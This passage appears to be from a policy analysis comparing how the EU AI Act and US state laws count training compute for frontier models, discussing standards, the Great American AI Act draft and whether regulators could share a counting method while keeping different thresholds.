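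In the EU, a standard on counting compute would need support from the Commission's guidelines or from a delegated act on measurement methods. When the Commission formally accepts a European standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding obligations. For general-purpose models, this presumption covers duties such as documentation and risk mitigation, but not the classification rules that contain the 10^25 test.

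No such standard is available, and none of the American bills would clearly produce one. The Great American AI Act, the 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June 2026, came closest. According to Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the draft's fourth title covered international cooperation, including American leadership on standards. *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the draft would also have established the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in law, with $300 million over three years.

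A centre with that budget could have developed a counting method and taken it to an international committee. But a general aim of leading on standards would not have required the centre to work on compute counting, or anyone else to adopt its method. The draft's frontier-safety duties would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, leaving little time to develop a standard and put it to use.

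The sponsors later divided the draft into separate bills. Eleven of them, containing most of the draft, cleared the House Science Committee in July, but Saxena reports that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act does not include the title on international cooperation. It requires large developers to explain how their safety frameworks incorporate widely accepted national and international approaches, but those approaches concern mitigating risk, not measuring compute.

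### Why a shared method does not require a shared threshold

The EU and the states could use the same method and keep their present thresholds. Suppose a model's total under that method is 5 × 10^25 operations. The EU would presume that the model has systemic risk, and the states would not treat it as a frontier model. The developer would do the calculation once and compare the result with both thresholds.

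The EU and the states have reasons to keep their thresholds different. The EU threshold creates only a presumption, while the state thresholds decide coverage in every case, so changing a state threshold changes coverage immediately. Legislators may also disagree about how much risk justifies regulation, which no measurement method can settle.

Matching the thresholds without matching the counting methods would achieve less. If the Commission raised its threshold to 10^26, the same as the state threshold, the larger hypothetical model would still be above it under the EU count (1.08 × 10^26) but below the state threshold under the state count (8.8 × 10^25).

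Regulators could share a method while still counting different activities. They could agree to use active parameters for mixture-of-experts models, define chip utilisation in the same way and require an explanation when the architectural and hardware estimates disagree. The EU would still count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, and the states would still apply their own statutory wording. A shared method would address the kind of problem that gives Llama 3.2 1B two estimates that differ by a factor of ten. New York's regulator and the Commission could probably both adopt one under their existing powers, which makes this the easiest part of the rules to align.

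Using the same wording for which compute counts would be harder still, because it would change which models each law covers. The states could adopt the EU scope and raise their threshold to compensate, but this could still change which models are covered. For the larger hypothetical model, the EU total is about 1.23 times the state total, so a threshold of 1.23 × 10^26 operations would leave its status unchanged. However, that threshold would exempt a model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations and no private synthetic data, which has the same total under both scopes and is a frontier model today.
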